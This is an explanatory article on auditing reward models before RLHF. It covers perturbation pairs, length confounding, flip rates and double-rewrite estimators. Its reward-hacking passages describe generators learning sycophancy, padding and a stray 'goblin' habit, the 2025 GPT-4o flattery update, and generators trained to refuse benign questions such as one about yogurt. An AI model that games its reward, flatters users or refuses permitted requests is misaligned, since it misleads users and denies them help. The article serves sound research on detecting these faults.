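# Auditing reward models with attribute-level perturbation tests before optimising against them

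## What a reward model score is and why it is tested before use

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, which represents how good the response is. Companies that build large language models use reward models in place of human judges because people could not grade every response in a training run. A second model, the generator, writes the responses, and training adjusts the generator so that its responses score higher. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

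If a reward model's score follows what people care about in an answer, a generator trained against it gets better at those things. If the score also rises with length, a confident tone, or agreement with the user, the generator will tend to pick up those habits too, whether or not they improve the answer. Auditing a reward model means finding out, before the training run, which of these attributes the score depends on.

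### From comparisons to a score

People find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives this as a main reason for collecting comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and the annotator's choice between them. To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the result on these comparisons.

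The formula that connects scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If the two responses score 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1, and σ(1) gives a probability of about 73% that the annotator will pick the first response. A difference of 2 would give about 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's actual choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked the first response and 1.31 if they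 picked the second. If they picked the second, the update lowers the first score and raises the second.

Adding 10 to both scores leaves the difference at 1 and the predicted probability at 0.73, so both versions of the reward model fit any set of comparisons equally well. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes more generally that r(x, y) + C(x) fits the data exactly as well as r(x, y), where C(x) can be any number and can differ for each prompt. A score of 3 for an answer about tax law and a score of 1 for a limerick therefore cannot be compared to tell which is the better piece of work. Researchers sometimes fix the offset by convention. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each reward model so that the generator's average score before optimisation was zero. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term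 to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The comparisons determine only the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt, and a perturbation test uses only that difference.

### Two ways of optimising against the score

Best-of-N sampling does not change the generator. It draws N responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores. Researchers measure how far this shifts the output using Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-N, the divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. This is about 1.8 for N = 16 and only about 10 for N = 60,000, so even a huge N keeps the output fairly close to what the generator would have written otherwise.

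Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The generator writes responses, the reward model scores them, an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones likelier, and the cycle repeats many times. To keep the generator from wandering off, developers subtract a penalty for distance from the starting point. With π for the generator in training and π₀ for the reference generator (the generator before optimisation), the aim is to maximise

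E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average E runs over prompts and over the responses that π writes, and β is the penalty weight. The KL term is the average, over those same responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each one has become. At β = 0.1, making a response ten times likelier costs 0.23 points of score, and at β = 1 it costs 2.3 points. A small β thus lets the generator move a long way for a small gain, and the generator that strikes the best balance has an exact formula in terms of π₀, r and β. (The letter varies between papers. Liu and colleagues write τ for the penalty weight, Eisenstein and colleagues write λ, and Gao and colleagues use β for something else entirely.)

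Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the penalty limits how far the generator moves but does not correct the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues note that a very small, well-aimed change can alter a generator's behaviour substantially while increasing KL only slightly. A stylistic habit, such as opening every answer with a compliment, is plausibly such a change.

### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

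Reward hacking occurs when the reward model's score rises but true quality doesn't rise to match, or falls. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, regard amplifying surface traits as its most common form. They count padding and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as examples.

A reward signal can teach a model a habit that its designers did not intend. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes this largely to a reward signal designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. Staff compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs on the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy signal scored the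 creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, and GPT-5.5 had already begun training by the time the company found the cause.

That comparison was close to an attribute audit, but it happened after the training it could have informed. It was also less controlled than a perturbation test, because two outputs on the same task differ in many ways besides one word.

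Systematic measurement of the problem began with Gao and colleagues. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own score kept rising. They called this over-optimisation. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-N, peaking at d = a/2b, and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held at N = 60,000. In their experiments, the KL penalty improved the gold score no more than early stopping would have, though they warned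 that this result might depend on their training settings.

Some later authors distinguish over-optimisation from reward hacking. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses "over-optimisation" only for a measurable decline under a stronger evaluator, and "reward hacking" more broadly for behaviour that earns score in ways the developer would not endorse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same kind of curve for methods that adjust the generator directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting those methods for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number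 of preference comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They tested the dependence on M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, and the fit was close. In its simplest form, the law implies that this 500-fold increase in data raises the achievable gain by a factor of only about 1.4, so collecting more comparisons helps, but it is slow and expensive.

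All of these curves describe how much quality is lost. To find out how the responses will get worse, such as by becoming longer, more flattering or prone to mentioning an odd subject like goblins, a developer has to look at what the score depends on.

### Why accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough

The standard check on a reward model is to hold out some human comparisons from training and count how often the model scores the preferred response higher. This is a useful measure, but it does not show how the model gets its answers right.

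In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 pairs, the preferred response is both better supported by evidence and longer in 700 pairs, and the rejected response is both in the other 300. A reward model that responded only to evidence and one that responded only to length would get the same 700 pairs right, so accuracy on this test set could not distinguish them. But a generator could raise its score from the length-based model by padding every answer, which would not raise its score from the evidence-based model.

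Real reward models diverge in a similar way even when they share training data. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in the random seed, then fitted each copy five times to the same human preferences, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so they were interchangeable by the usual check. But given the same 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs scored different ones highest more than half the time. Reinforcement learning against one of the models widened the disagreement.

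Accuracy is also a weak guide to how training will go. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models against 13 reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain from training against it stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. They explain this partly by the fact that some ranking errors are less harmful than others. If the wrongly favoured response still scores below the average for the language model being trained, training will generally not move towards it. They too used another reward model as the stand-in for truth, so the exact figures deserve some caution. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports a smaller example, in which two reward models predicted preferences about equally well but one was clearly better to train against.

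Eisenstein and colleagues averaged several reward models so that their errors might cancel out. This helped, but the generators still learned to exploit errors that all the reward models shared. Summarisers became too wordy when optimised for summary quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Comparing reward models with one another can expose only the errors they do not share, so at some point they must also be compared with human judgements.

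In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, and the company began withdrawing it within days. The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the company thinks probably favoured agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations had generally looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the model. None of the pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy.

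### The idea of the audit

An attribute audit directly measures how much a reward model's score depends on an attribute such as length or confidence. The auditor changes that attribute in a response, keeps everything else as fixed as possible, and records how the score changes. Both versions answer the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant C(x) cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The average change over many prompts is the attribute effect. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an effect of +0.5 implies that annotators would choose the altered version about 62% of the time. If people who see the same pairs are indifferent or prefer the original, the reward model is rewarding the attribute when it should not, and optimisation can push the generator to produce more of it. The audit requires only rewriting, scoring and some human judgement, whereas reinforcement learning requires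 repeatedly sampling from the generator and updating it. The audit is most useful as a diagnosis, because a reward model that developers have patched until it passes can still fail under optimisation.

The comparison with people must consider the prompt as well as the attribute. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a harmlessness reward model that gave high scores to refusals. Generators trained with it learned to refuse questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" A second reward model, not used in training, penalised those refusals. This conflict did not arise on another dataset, where the prompts were harmful and refusing was the right response. An auditor who averaged the effect of refusal on the score over both kinds of prompt could easily get a reasonable-looking number and miss the fault.

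## Making pairs of responses that differ in one attribute

An attribute audit compares two versions of a response, called a counterfactual pair. The second version represents what the first would have been if one attribute, such as confidence, had been different. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a strict ideal in which the target attribute and everything it affects change, while every other influence on the original text stays the same. No known procedure produces such a text on demand, so auditors approximate it and then check how close they came.

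### From a definition to a checked pair

The auditor first defines the attribute in a way that a person or a program can apply to any response. Some attributes can be counted. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown. Confidence and agreement are harder to measure. An auditor might define a confident response as one that makes its claims without hedges such as "may" or "usually", and have a language model judge responses by that definition. If "confident" could also mean "authoritative", some rewrites will drop hedges and others will add citations, and the average effect will not measure either change on its own.

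The prompts and source responses have to allow the attribute to vary. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For the first three, they took 100 single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models' answers. Testing sycophancy requires a user who expresses an opinion, so they generated 100 questions like "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about research, where a vague answer is clearly a fault. GPT-4o wrote the responses. An auditor preparing for a particular training run would do better to draw responses from the reference generator, since optimisation will start from the kind of responses it produces.

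After the edit, the auditor applies the definition again to confirm that the attribute changed. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) sorts responses into five length bands, so a program can confirm that an edited response is in the right band.

Checking that the rest stayed the same is much harder, because "the rest" has no definition. For some of its edits, *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) used a model that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and tried again whenever the similarity fell below 0.7 (identical texts score 1). This catches garbled rewrites, but an edit that changes one crucial word would probably pass. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether two texts have the same content. It rejected only about 0.2% of the pairs meant to keep the content fixed and about 1% of those meant to keep the length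 fixed. These rates alone don't show whether the rewriter was very good or the filter was lenient.

Human checking can reject a far larger share of pairs. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had a language model insert factual errors into correct answers. Annotators kept a prompt only if the original answer was right and the error had been inserted, which left 183 of 519 prompts. Inserting an error is a different task from changing length, so the two rejection rates aren't directly comparable. Still, an auditor who reads none of the pairs has little assurance that they are valid.

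The reward model's own scores offer another check. *RATE* (2024) describes rewriting a response to change the attribute, rewriting it again to change the attribute back, and comparing the scores with those of the originals. If the scores do not return to their original distribution, the rewriter has altered something else that the reward model responds to. (The same double rewrite can also cancel some of the off-target change, and Bharadwaj and colleagues used it for that purpose.)

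### Rules, people and language models as editors

Fixed rules give the auditor the most control, because the auditor knows exactly what changed. The 28 edits in reWordBench include putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text, adding spaces around punctuation, and swapping two neighbouring letters in half of the words. A rule can also put "Great question!" in front of every response. Rules take almost no compute, but they cannot handle attributes that depend on meaning. For example, a rule that deletes "may" turns "exercise may reduce stress" into "exercise reduce stress", which is both more confident and ungrammatical. Either difference could change the reward model's score.

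A careful human editor would fix the verb, and could also notice that a sentence has become misleading or that a cut has removed the reason for a recommendation. But human editors are slow and expensive, and two of them may understand "more confident" differently. Liu and colleagues had people check a language model's edits, and Bharadwaj and colleagues had them judge finished pairs. Both are probably better uses of people's time than making the edits.

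Language models can make edits that depend on meaning, and can make them in large numbers. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to produce about 945,000 edited comparisons from 50,000 original pairs. However, a language model prompted to change one attribute tends to change others too.

### One response, edited three ways

Suppose a user writes, "I think running is the best way to lower blood pressure. Is it?" The table shows an invented response and three edits of it.

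| Version | Response | Off-target changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Running usually lowers blood pressure a little, and so do cycling and brisk walking. | |
| Longer | Running usually lowers blood pressure a little, and so do cycling and brisk walking, because regular aerobic exercise helps the blood vessels relax. | Adds an explanation |
| More confident | Running lowers blood pressure, and so do cycling and brisk walking. | Drops the size of the effect; three words shorter |
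| More agreeable | You're right, running is the best way to lower blood pressure! Cycling and brisk walking help too. | Makes a new claim; drops both qualifications; adds an exclamation mark; three words longer |

If the longer version scores higher, the reward model may be rewarding its explanation rather than its length, and a reader might well want that explanation. The confident version is both shorter and less informative than the original. If its score falls, the reward model may be penalising the confidence or the absence of the words "a little".

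The agreeable version is also less accurate, because it endorses a doubtful claim by the user. Rewriting can't fix this, so the auditor has to avoid it by choosing prompts where the user is right or the question is a matter of taste. A response to those prompts can agree without becoming false.

Published examples have the same faults. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate the length edit with a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise. The longer version recommends at least 30 minutes of jogging or cycling a day, mentions the hormone cortisol, replaces plain words with technical ones, and changes the claim that exercise works to a claim that people "may" benefit. It therefore differs in information, jargon and confidence as well as length. Their sycophancy edit replaces an appeal to research with praise for the question. Such off-target changes can hide an effect as easily as inflate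 one. The reward model might raise the score for the flattery and lower it about as much for the missing evidence, leaving a difference near zero.

### Edits that should leave the score alone and edits that should move it

The auditor also needs to know how a good reward model's scores would compare within each pair. In an invariance test, the edit should not change the score. For example, renaming the variables in a program doesn't change what the program does. In a directional test, the edit makes the response better or worse in a known way, so the score should rise or fall with it. A reward model that gave every response the same score would pass every invariance test, so an audit needs both kinds.

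Few edits are perfectly neutral. Wu and colleagues point out that wrapping a response in quotation marks preserves its meaning but arguably worsens its style, which could justify a lower score. They therefore make the same edit to both responses in a comparison and check whether the better one still scores higher. In their mathematics problems, the correct solution always gave its answer in a box, while the incorrect one used an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the model had partly been relying on format to identify correct solutions.

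An auditor usually has to edit one response in each pair and leave the other unchanged. Suppose a reward model adds two points to any response that contains bold text. If the auditor adds bold text to both responses, both scores rise by two, their order stays the same, and the auditor misses the fault.

*DynaCF* (2026) makes the one-sided edit. It strips formatting, wordiness or tone from the preferred response, leaves the rejected response alone, and measures how far the margin between their scores moves:

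Δ = | [r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)] − [r(x, y′) − r(x, y⁻)] | = | r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y′) |

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y′ its edited version and y⁻ the rejected response. The score of y⁻ cancels out, so Δ is the size of the score change between y⁺ and y′. *DynaCF* also records whether y′ scores below y⁻. The absolute value suits an invariance test, where a change in either direction is a fault, but an auditor who wants to know what a generator will learn has to keep the sign.

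An example from RM-Bench combines a directional test with something close to an invariance test. A reward model with 8 billion parameters gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a decorative closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66. This is one example from a 2024 model, and RM-Bench presumably includes it because it is striking, but it shows why a score change from a single edit is hard to interpret without another to compare it with.

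Length, lists and confidence don't fit either kind of test well because, as with refusals, their value depends on the prompt. A numbered list improves a recipe but spoils a condolence letter, so people have to supply the expected answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per attribute and compared the majority with the models' choices. The reward models favoured the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but they disagreed with the human majority in only about 15%, because people mostly preferred the lists too.

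### Separating length from content

Length needs separate treatment because longer answers usually contain more content. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer responses are over-represented among those annotators chose, and that reward models' scores have tracked length since RLHF was first used on language models. It also warns that suppressing length across the board can remove informative content. An auditor therefore has to find out how much of a longer answer's extra score comes from its length and how much from its added content.

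A third version of the response can separate the effect of length from the effect of added facts. Suppose a short answer scores 1.0 and a longer one with additional facts scores 2.0. The auditor pads the short answer to the same length as the longer one without adding facts, and the padded version scores 1.6. Length then accounts for 0.6 of the one-point gain and the facts for 0.4. This split is approximate because padding tends to read badly. If the reward model penalises clumsy prose, the true reward for length is larger than 0.6.

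Kim and colleagues apply the same idea on a large scale with two sets of edits. The first changes a response's length through filler, repetition or simplification while keeping its content fixed, and the second removes details or substitutes different information while keeping the length fixed. To diagnose a comparison, they rescore it with several variants of one response that differ in length but keep its meaning. They count the comparison as length-biased if more than half of the variants reverse the reward model's original choice.

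By this rule, 23,651 of 49,861 comparisons (47.43%) were length-biased. This share can't be generalised to all comparisons, because the researchers kept only those in which annotators preferred the longer response and the two lengths fell in different bands, which is where length bias is easiest to find. They also used a small reward model, with 3 billion parameters. Their length edits include changes of format, so formatting may have caused some of the reversals.

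Shortening a response without changing anything else is harder than padding it. You can add filler to any answer, but you can't cut a dense 300-word answer to 100 words without losing content. A test that only shortens responses will therefore tend to overstate the reward for length, because some of the drop in score comes from the missing content.

RM-Bench (Liu et al.) instead varies both correctness and style. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, each written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The styles match in three of them. The correct response has the more elaborate style in another three, which are easy for a reward model that favours elaboration, and the incorrect response has it in the remaining three, which are hard for such a model. A reward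 model whose scores depended only on correctness would do well on all nine, so a large gap between the easy and hard comparisons is a sign that style is influencing the score. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) still uses this design.

It works well for testing whether a reward model can recognise a correct answer when it is presented plainly. It is less suited to measuring the effect of length alone, because GPT-4o made the short versions by summarising, which also removed content. In the chat questions, the correct responses shrank from an average of 351 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 40. Removing the Markdown also shortened them, from 423 tokens to 351, though the markup itself accounts for some of that.

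### Counting the edits that reverse a preference

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, use edited responses to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. They listed 15 attributes: avoidance of answering, appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity and verbosity. Some came from earlier research and others from language models' suggestions.

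For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in the two responses. It then rewrites the higher-scoring response to be worse on that attribute and the lower-scoring response to be better, concentrating on those words, which keeps the edits small. One comparison yields 30 edited responses, and the reward model scores each one against the unedited version of the other response.

The paper calls an edit a counterfactual if it reverses the preference and a semifactual if it does not. This use of "counterfactual" is narrower than in "counterfactual pair", which places no condition on the score. In the paper's example, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam. The higher-scoring response recommends revising bonding types and practising with a friend, and the lower-scoring one vaguely suggests reading a book. Changing "bonding types" to "some things" makes the first response less helpful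 and lowers its score, but it still scores higher than the second. Changing "practise with a friend" to "copy from a friend" encourages cheating, and the first response then scores lower than the second. On this comparison, the reward model is more sensitive to harmlessness than to helpfulness.

To describe the reward model as a whole, they repeat this over many comparisons and calculate a flip rate for each attribute:

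flip rate = comparisons in which the edit reverses the preference ÷ comparisons tested.

The 15 flip rates form a sensitivity profile, which can show, for instance, that one reward model reacts more strongly to privacy risks than another. The method then looks for individual comparisons whose score changes best match the profile, to show typical behaviour in actual text. The method needs only the scores, so it works on reward models whose internals are unavailable.

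They tested three open-source reward models from the OpenAssistant project, two with 0.4 billion parameters and one with 1.4 billion. They took 150 comparisons each from HelpSteer2, whose responses run to about 800 words, and from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, whose responses are usually a few sentences. As baselines, they also generated edits with Polyjuice, an older tool built on GPT-2, and by asking GPT-4o for 15 random changes not aimed at any attribute. They measured how often each method found at least one edit that reversed the reward model's preference and at least one that did not, how close the edits stayed to the original, and how much they varied. They judged their method effective on these measures, and a separate test supported picking out the relevant words before editing. The reward models are very small by current standards, so the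 method is of more lasting interest than these models' particular profiles.

The approach has two weaknesses as an audit. First, the template in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), which reuses the attribute prompts, shows the rewriter both responses and both scores, then asks for a response that is better both overall and on the named attribute. This is a reasonable way to find edits that reverse a preference, but it also encourages the rewriter to improve other attributes. Second, the attributes overlap. For example, "revise some things" is less helpful, less informative and less clear than "revise bonding types".

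The other weakness of a flip rate is that it depends on how far apart the two scores were to begin with. An edit that lowers a score by 0.5 can reverse a preference when the original gap was 0.3, but not when the gap was 2. Two reward models could penalise vagueness by the same amount and have flip rates of 60% and 20% because one spreads its scores more widely. The choice of pairs also affects the flip rate. Jiang and colleagues kept only those HelpSteer2 pairs in which one response was better on every rated aspect, and such pairs probably have wide gaps that few single edits can close. An auditor who has already scored the edited responses can avoid this problem without further scoring by recording how far each score moved as well as whether the preference flipped.

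## Estimating the effect of one attribute on the score

Once an auditor has recorded how far each edit moved the score, the next step is to combine those movements into the attribute effect. Write y(1) for the version of a response that has the attribute and y(0) for the version that lacks it. Then

attribute effect = E[r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0))],

where the average runs over the prompts and responses in the audit set. Statisticians call this an average treatment effect (ATE), by analogy with a drug trial. Adding the attribute is the treatment and the score is the outcome. A patient either took the drug or didn't, and in the same way each response in the audit set exists in only one of its two versions. The auditor has to construct or estimate the other.

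The definition treats an attribute as either present or absent. For a quantity such as length, the auditor can set a threshold or ask for a "longer" or "shorter" version.

### Responses that have the attribute and responses that lack it

The average can also run over only part of the audit set. With w = 1 for a response that already has the attribute and w = 0 for one that lacks it, the two variants are

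effect where present (ATT) = E[r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0)) | w = 1]

effect where absent (ATU) = E[r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0)) | w = 0].

The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) is the average amount that responses with the attribute would lose in score if it were removed. The average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) is the average amount that responses without the attribute would gain if it were added. Both subtract the score without the attribute from the score with it, so a positive value means the attribute raises the score. The overall effect is the average of the two, weighted by the number of responses in each group. For example, if 300 responses are confident, with an effect of 0.2, and 700 are hedged, with an effect of 0.6, the overall effect of confidence is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48.

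The variants can differ because the two groups contain different responses. Confident responses might mostly answer simple factual questions, where tone barely changes the score, while hedged ones answer medical questions, where tone changes it a lot. Returns can also diminish, so adding 100 words to a one-line answer may raise its score more than cutting 100 words from a 600-word answer lowers it. *RATE* notes that people's preferences are often asymmetric, so we have little reason to expect symmetry from a model trained on them. The ATU is the relevant estimate for an auditor who wants to know how much a generator could gain from adding an attribute that its responses mostly lack.

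### Comparing labelled groups

The cheapest estimator needs no rewriting. The auditor labels each response as having or lacking the attribute and subtracts one group's average score from the other's:

group comparison = (mean score where w = 1) − (mean score where w = 0).

However, the groups usually differ in more than the attribute. For example, a reward model might give 2 points to every correct answer and 0 to every incorrect one, regardless of length. If 80 of 100 long answers in the audit set are correct, but only 30 of 100 short ones are, the long answers average 1.6 points and the short ones 0.6. The group comparison then gives an effect of 1.0 for length, when the true effect is zero. Correctness is a confounder, meaning that it affects the score and is correlated with the attribute under test. A larger audit set would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

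Correlations between an attribute and the score have the same weakness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and score of 0.37 for one 8-billion-parameter reward model and 0.27 for another on the RewardBench 2 test set. (A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association.) The second model is from the Skywork family, which the paper describes as trained to have no length bias. The correlation can't show whether that training failed or the longer answers in the test set were simply better.

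An auditor could try to adjust statistically for the confounders, but that requires knowing and measuring them all. Rewriting a response to change the attribute avoids this requirement, because the edited version starts with the same topic, facts and mistakes as the original.

### Comparing a response with its rewrite

Write Re(y, 1) for the rewriter's attempt to add the attribute to y, and Re(y, 0) for its attempt to remove it. The single-rewrite estimator averages these differences:

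if the response has the attribute: r(x, y) − r(x, Re(y, 0))

if it lacks the attribute: r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, y).

This removes the confounding between groups, but the rewriter's off-target changes now affect the estimate. In an example from *RATE*, a review full of typos has the attribute under test and scores −7.6. The rewriter removes the attribute and also fixes the typos, and the new version scores −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which looks like a heavy penalty for the attribute but may come entirely from the typos.

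If a rewrite also tidies the text, it biases the estimate in opposite directions in the two groups. Suppose tidier text scores p points higher. Where the attribute is present, the rewrite removes it, so the estimate is the true effect minus p; where the attribute is absent, the rewrite adds it, so the estimate is the true effect plus p. The ATT and the ATU can therefore differ even when the attribute's true effect is the same in both groups. The errors generally cancel in the overall average only if the groups are equally large and tidying raises the score by the same amount in both.

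The results of *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) may show the effect of a rewriter that polishes text as it edits. *RewardExplainer* used language models to suggest behaviours that might explain why a reward model scored one response above another. A rewriter then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removed it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. With suggestions from GPT-4o and a reward model called FsfairX, adding the behaviour worked in 45.6% of cases and removing it in 43.5%, but both edits worked in only 35.6%. Additions succeeded more often than removals in 21 of the 24 combinations of method and reward model. Polishing would produce this pattern, since it helps an addition raise the score and stops a removal from lowering it. But lower-scoring responses also have more room to improve, so polishing may not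 explain the whole difference.

### Comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite

*RATE*, which David Reber and colleagues presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, corrects for this with the double rewrite, which changes the attribute and then changes it back. The name stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. To estimate an effect, the auditor compares the two rewritten texts with each other instead of with the original:

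if the response has the attribute: r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0))

if it lacks the attribute: r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Averaging the differences where the attribute is present estimates the ATT, and averaging them where it is absent estimates the ATU. With n₁ responses in the first group and n₀ in the second, the overall estimate is

[n₁ / (n₁ + n₀)] × ATT estimate + [n₀ / (n₁ + n₀)] × ATU estimate.

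In the typo example, the rewriter puts the attribute back and the resulting text scores −5.6 again, so the double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. This estimate compares two typo-free texts and does not use the original's score, so the typos no longer affect the result.

A short derivation shows when this works. Split the score into two parts. The part A(w, z) depends on the attribute and on features that the rewriter leaves alone, such as topic and language, which z represents. The part B(e) depends on features that the rewriter may disturb, such as spelling and word choice, which e represents. For a response that has the attribute, the first rewrite scores A(0, z) + B(e₁) and the second scores A(1, z) + B(e₂). The difference is

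A(1, z) − A(0, z) + B(e₂) − B(e₁).

If the rewriter changes spelling and wording in the same way whether it is adding or removing the attribute, B(e₁) and B(e₂) are equal on average and cancel. This leaves A(1, z) − A(0, z), which is also the attribute's effect in the original text, because the original's spelling would add the same amount to the score with or without the attribute.

The paper's theorem assumes that the scores have upper and lower limits, that the prompt-response pairs are independent draws from one population, and that this population contains responses both with and without the attribute. If rewriting errors are also the same in both directions and simply add to the score, all three double-rewrite estimates are right on average. Their typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many responses.

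### When the errors do not cancel

Real rewriters can make different errors in different directions. One response in the paper's samples is labelled "negative", although it calls bouillabaisse a great example of a seafood soup. GPT-4o made it more positive, with "a wonderful example", and then made it negative again, with "a disappointing example of a seafood soup". The reward model ArmoRM scored the three versions 0.100, 0.102 and 0.051. The estimated effect of positive sentiment is 0.002 with the single rewrite and 0.052 with the double rewrite. The positive rewrite is sensible but the negative one is strange, and the double-rewrite estimate includes the effect of that strangeness. The paper recommends avoiding data where the attribute doesn't properly apply. For instance, a neutral question about folding clothes was rewritten to ask whether they should be "annoyingly the same size".

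The assumption that errors are additive fails when the attribute matters more in some texts than in others. Suppose a reward model adds half a point for confidence in clean text and nothing for confidence in text full of typos. If every response in the audit set is full of typos and the rewriter fixes them all, the double rewrite compares two clean texts. It gives an effect of 0.5, although the effect on the responses in the audit set is zero. This is an interaction between two attributes, and a double rewrite alone can't reveal it. Using responses from a reference generator that already writes clean text should reduce the problem, because the rewriter then has less to fix.

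The second rewrite can also fail to restore what the first removed. Another prompt asked for hits from the early 2000s, and the original response listed five songs with details of each. When asked to make this response less helpful, GPT-4o replaced the list with "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When asked to make that more helpful, it added a friendly opening but no songs. The original, first rewrite and second rewrite scored 0.102, 0.059 and 0.068, so the estimated effect of helpfulness is 0.009 with the double rewrite and 0.043 with the single rewrite. The single rewrite is probably closer to the true effect, because GPT-4o could not recover the songs from the first rewrite and, in these experiments, was not given the prompt.

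The rewriter sometimes fails to change the attribute. One retelling of a Bible story scored 0.15391 before and after each of two helpfulness edits, and its text apparently stayed the same. Such failures pull the estimate towards zero and can make a biased reward model look unbiased. An auditor should therefore check the attribute in the original and after each edit.

### Tests with a known answer

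Nobody knows the true effect of length on a real reward model's scores, so *RATE* includes tests where the true effect is known or at least predictable. One test measures the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should barely change its score. *RATE* adds typos to the reviews that start with a vowel, so a method that confuses the effect of the typos with the effect of the vowel will wrongly find that starting with a vowel lowers the score.

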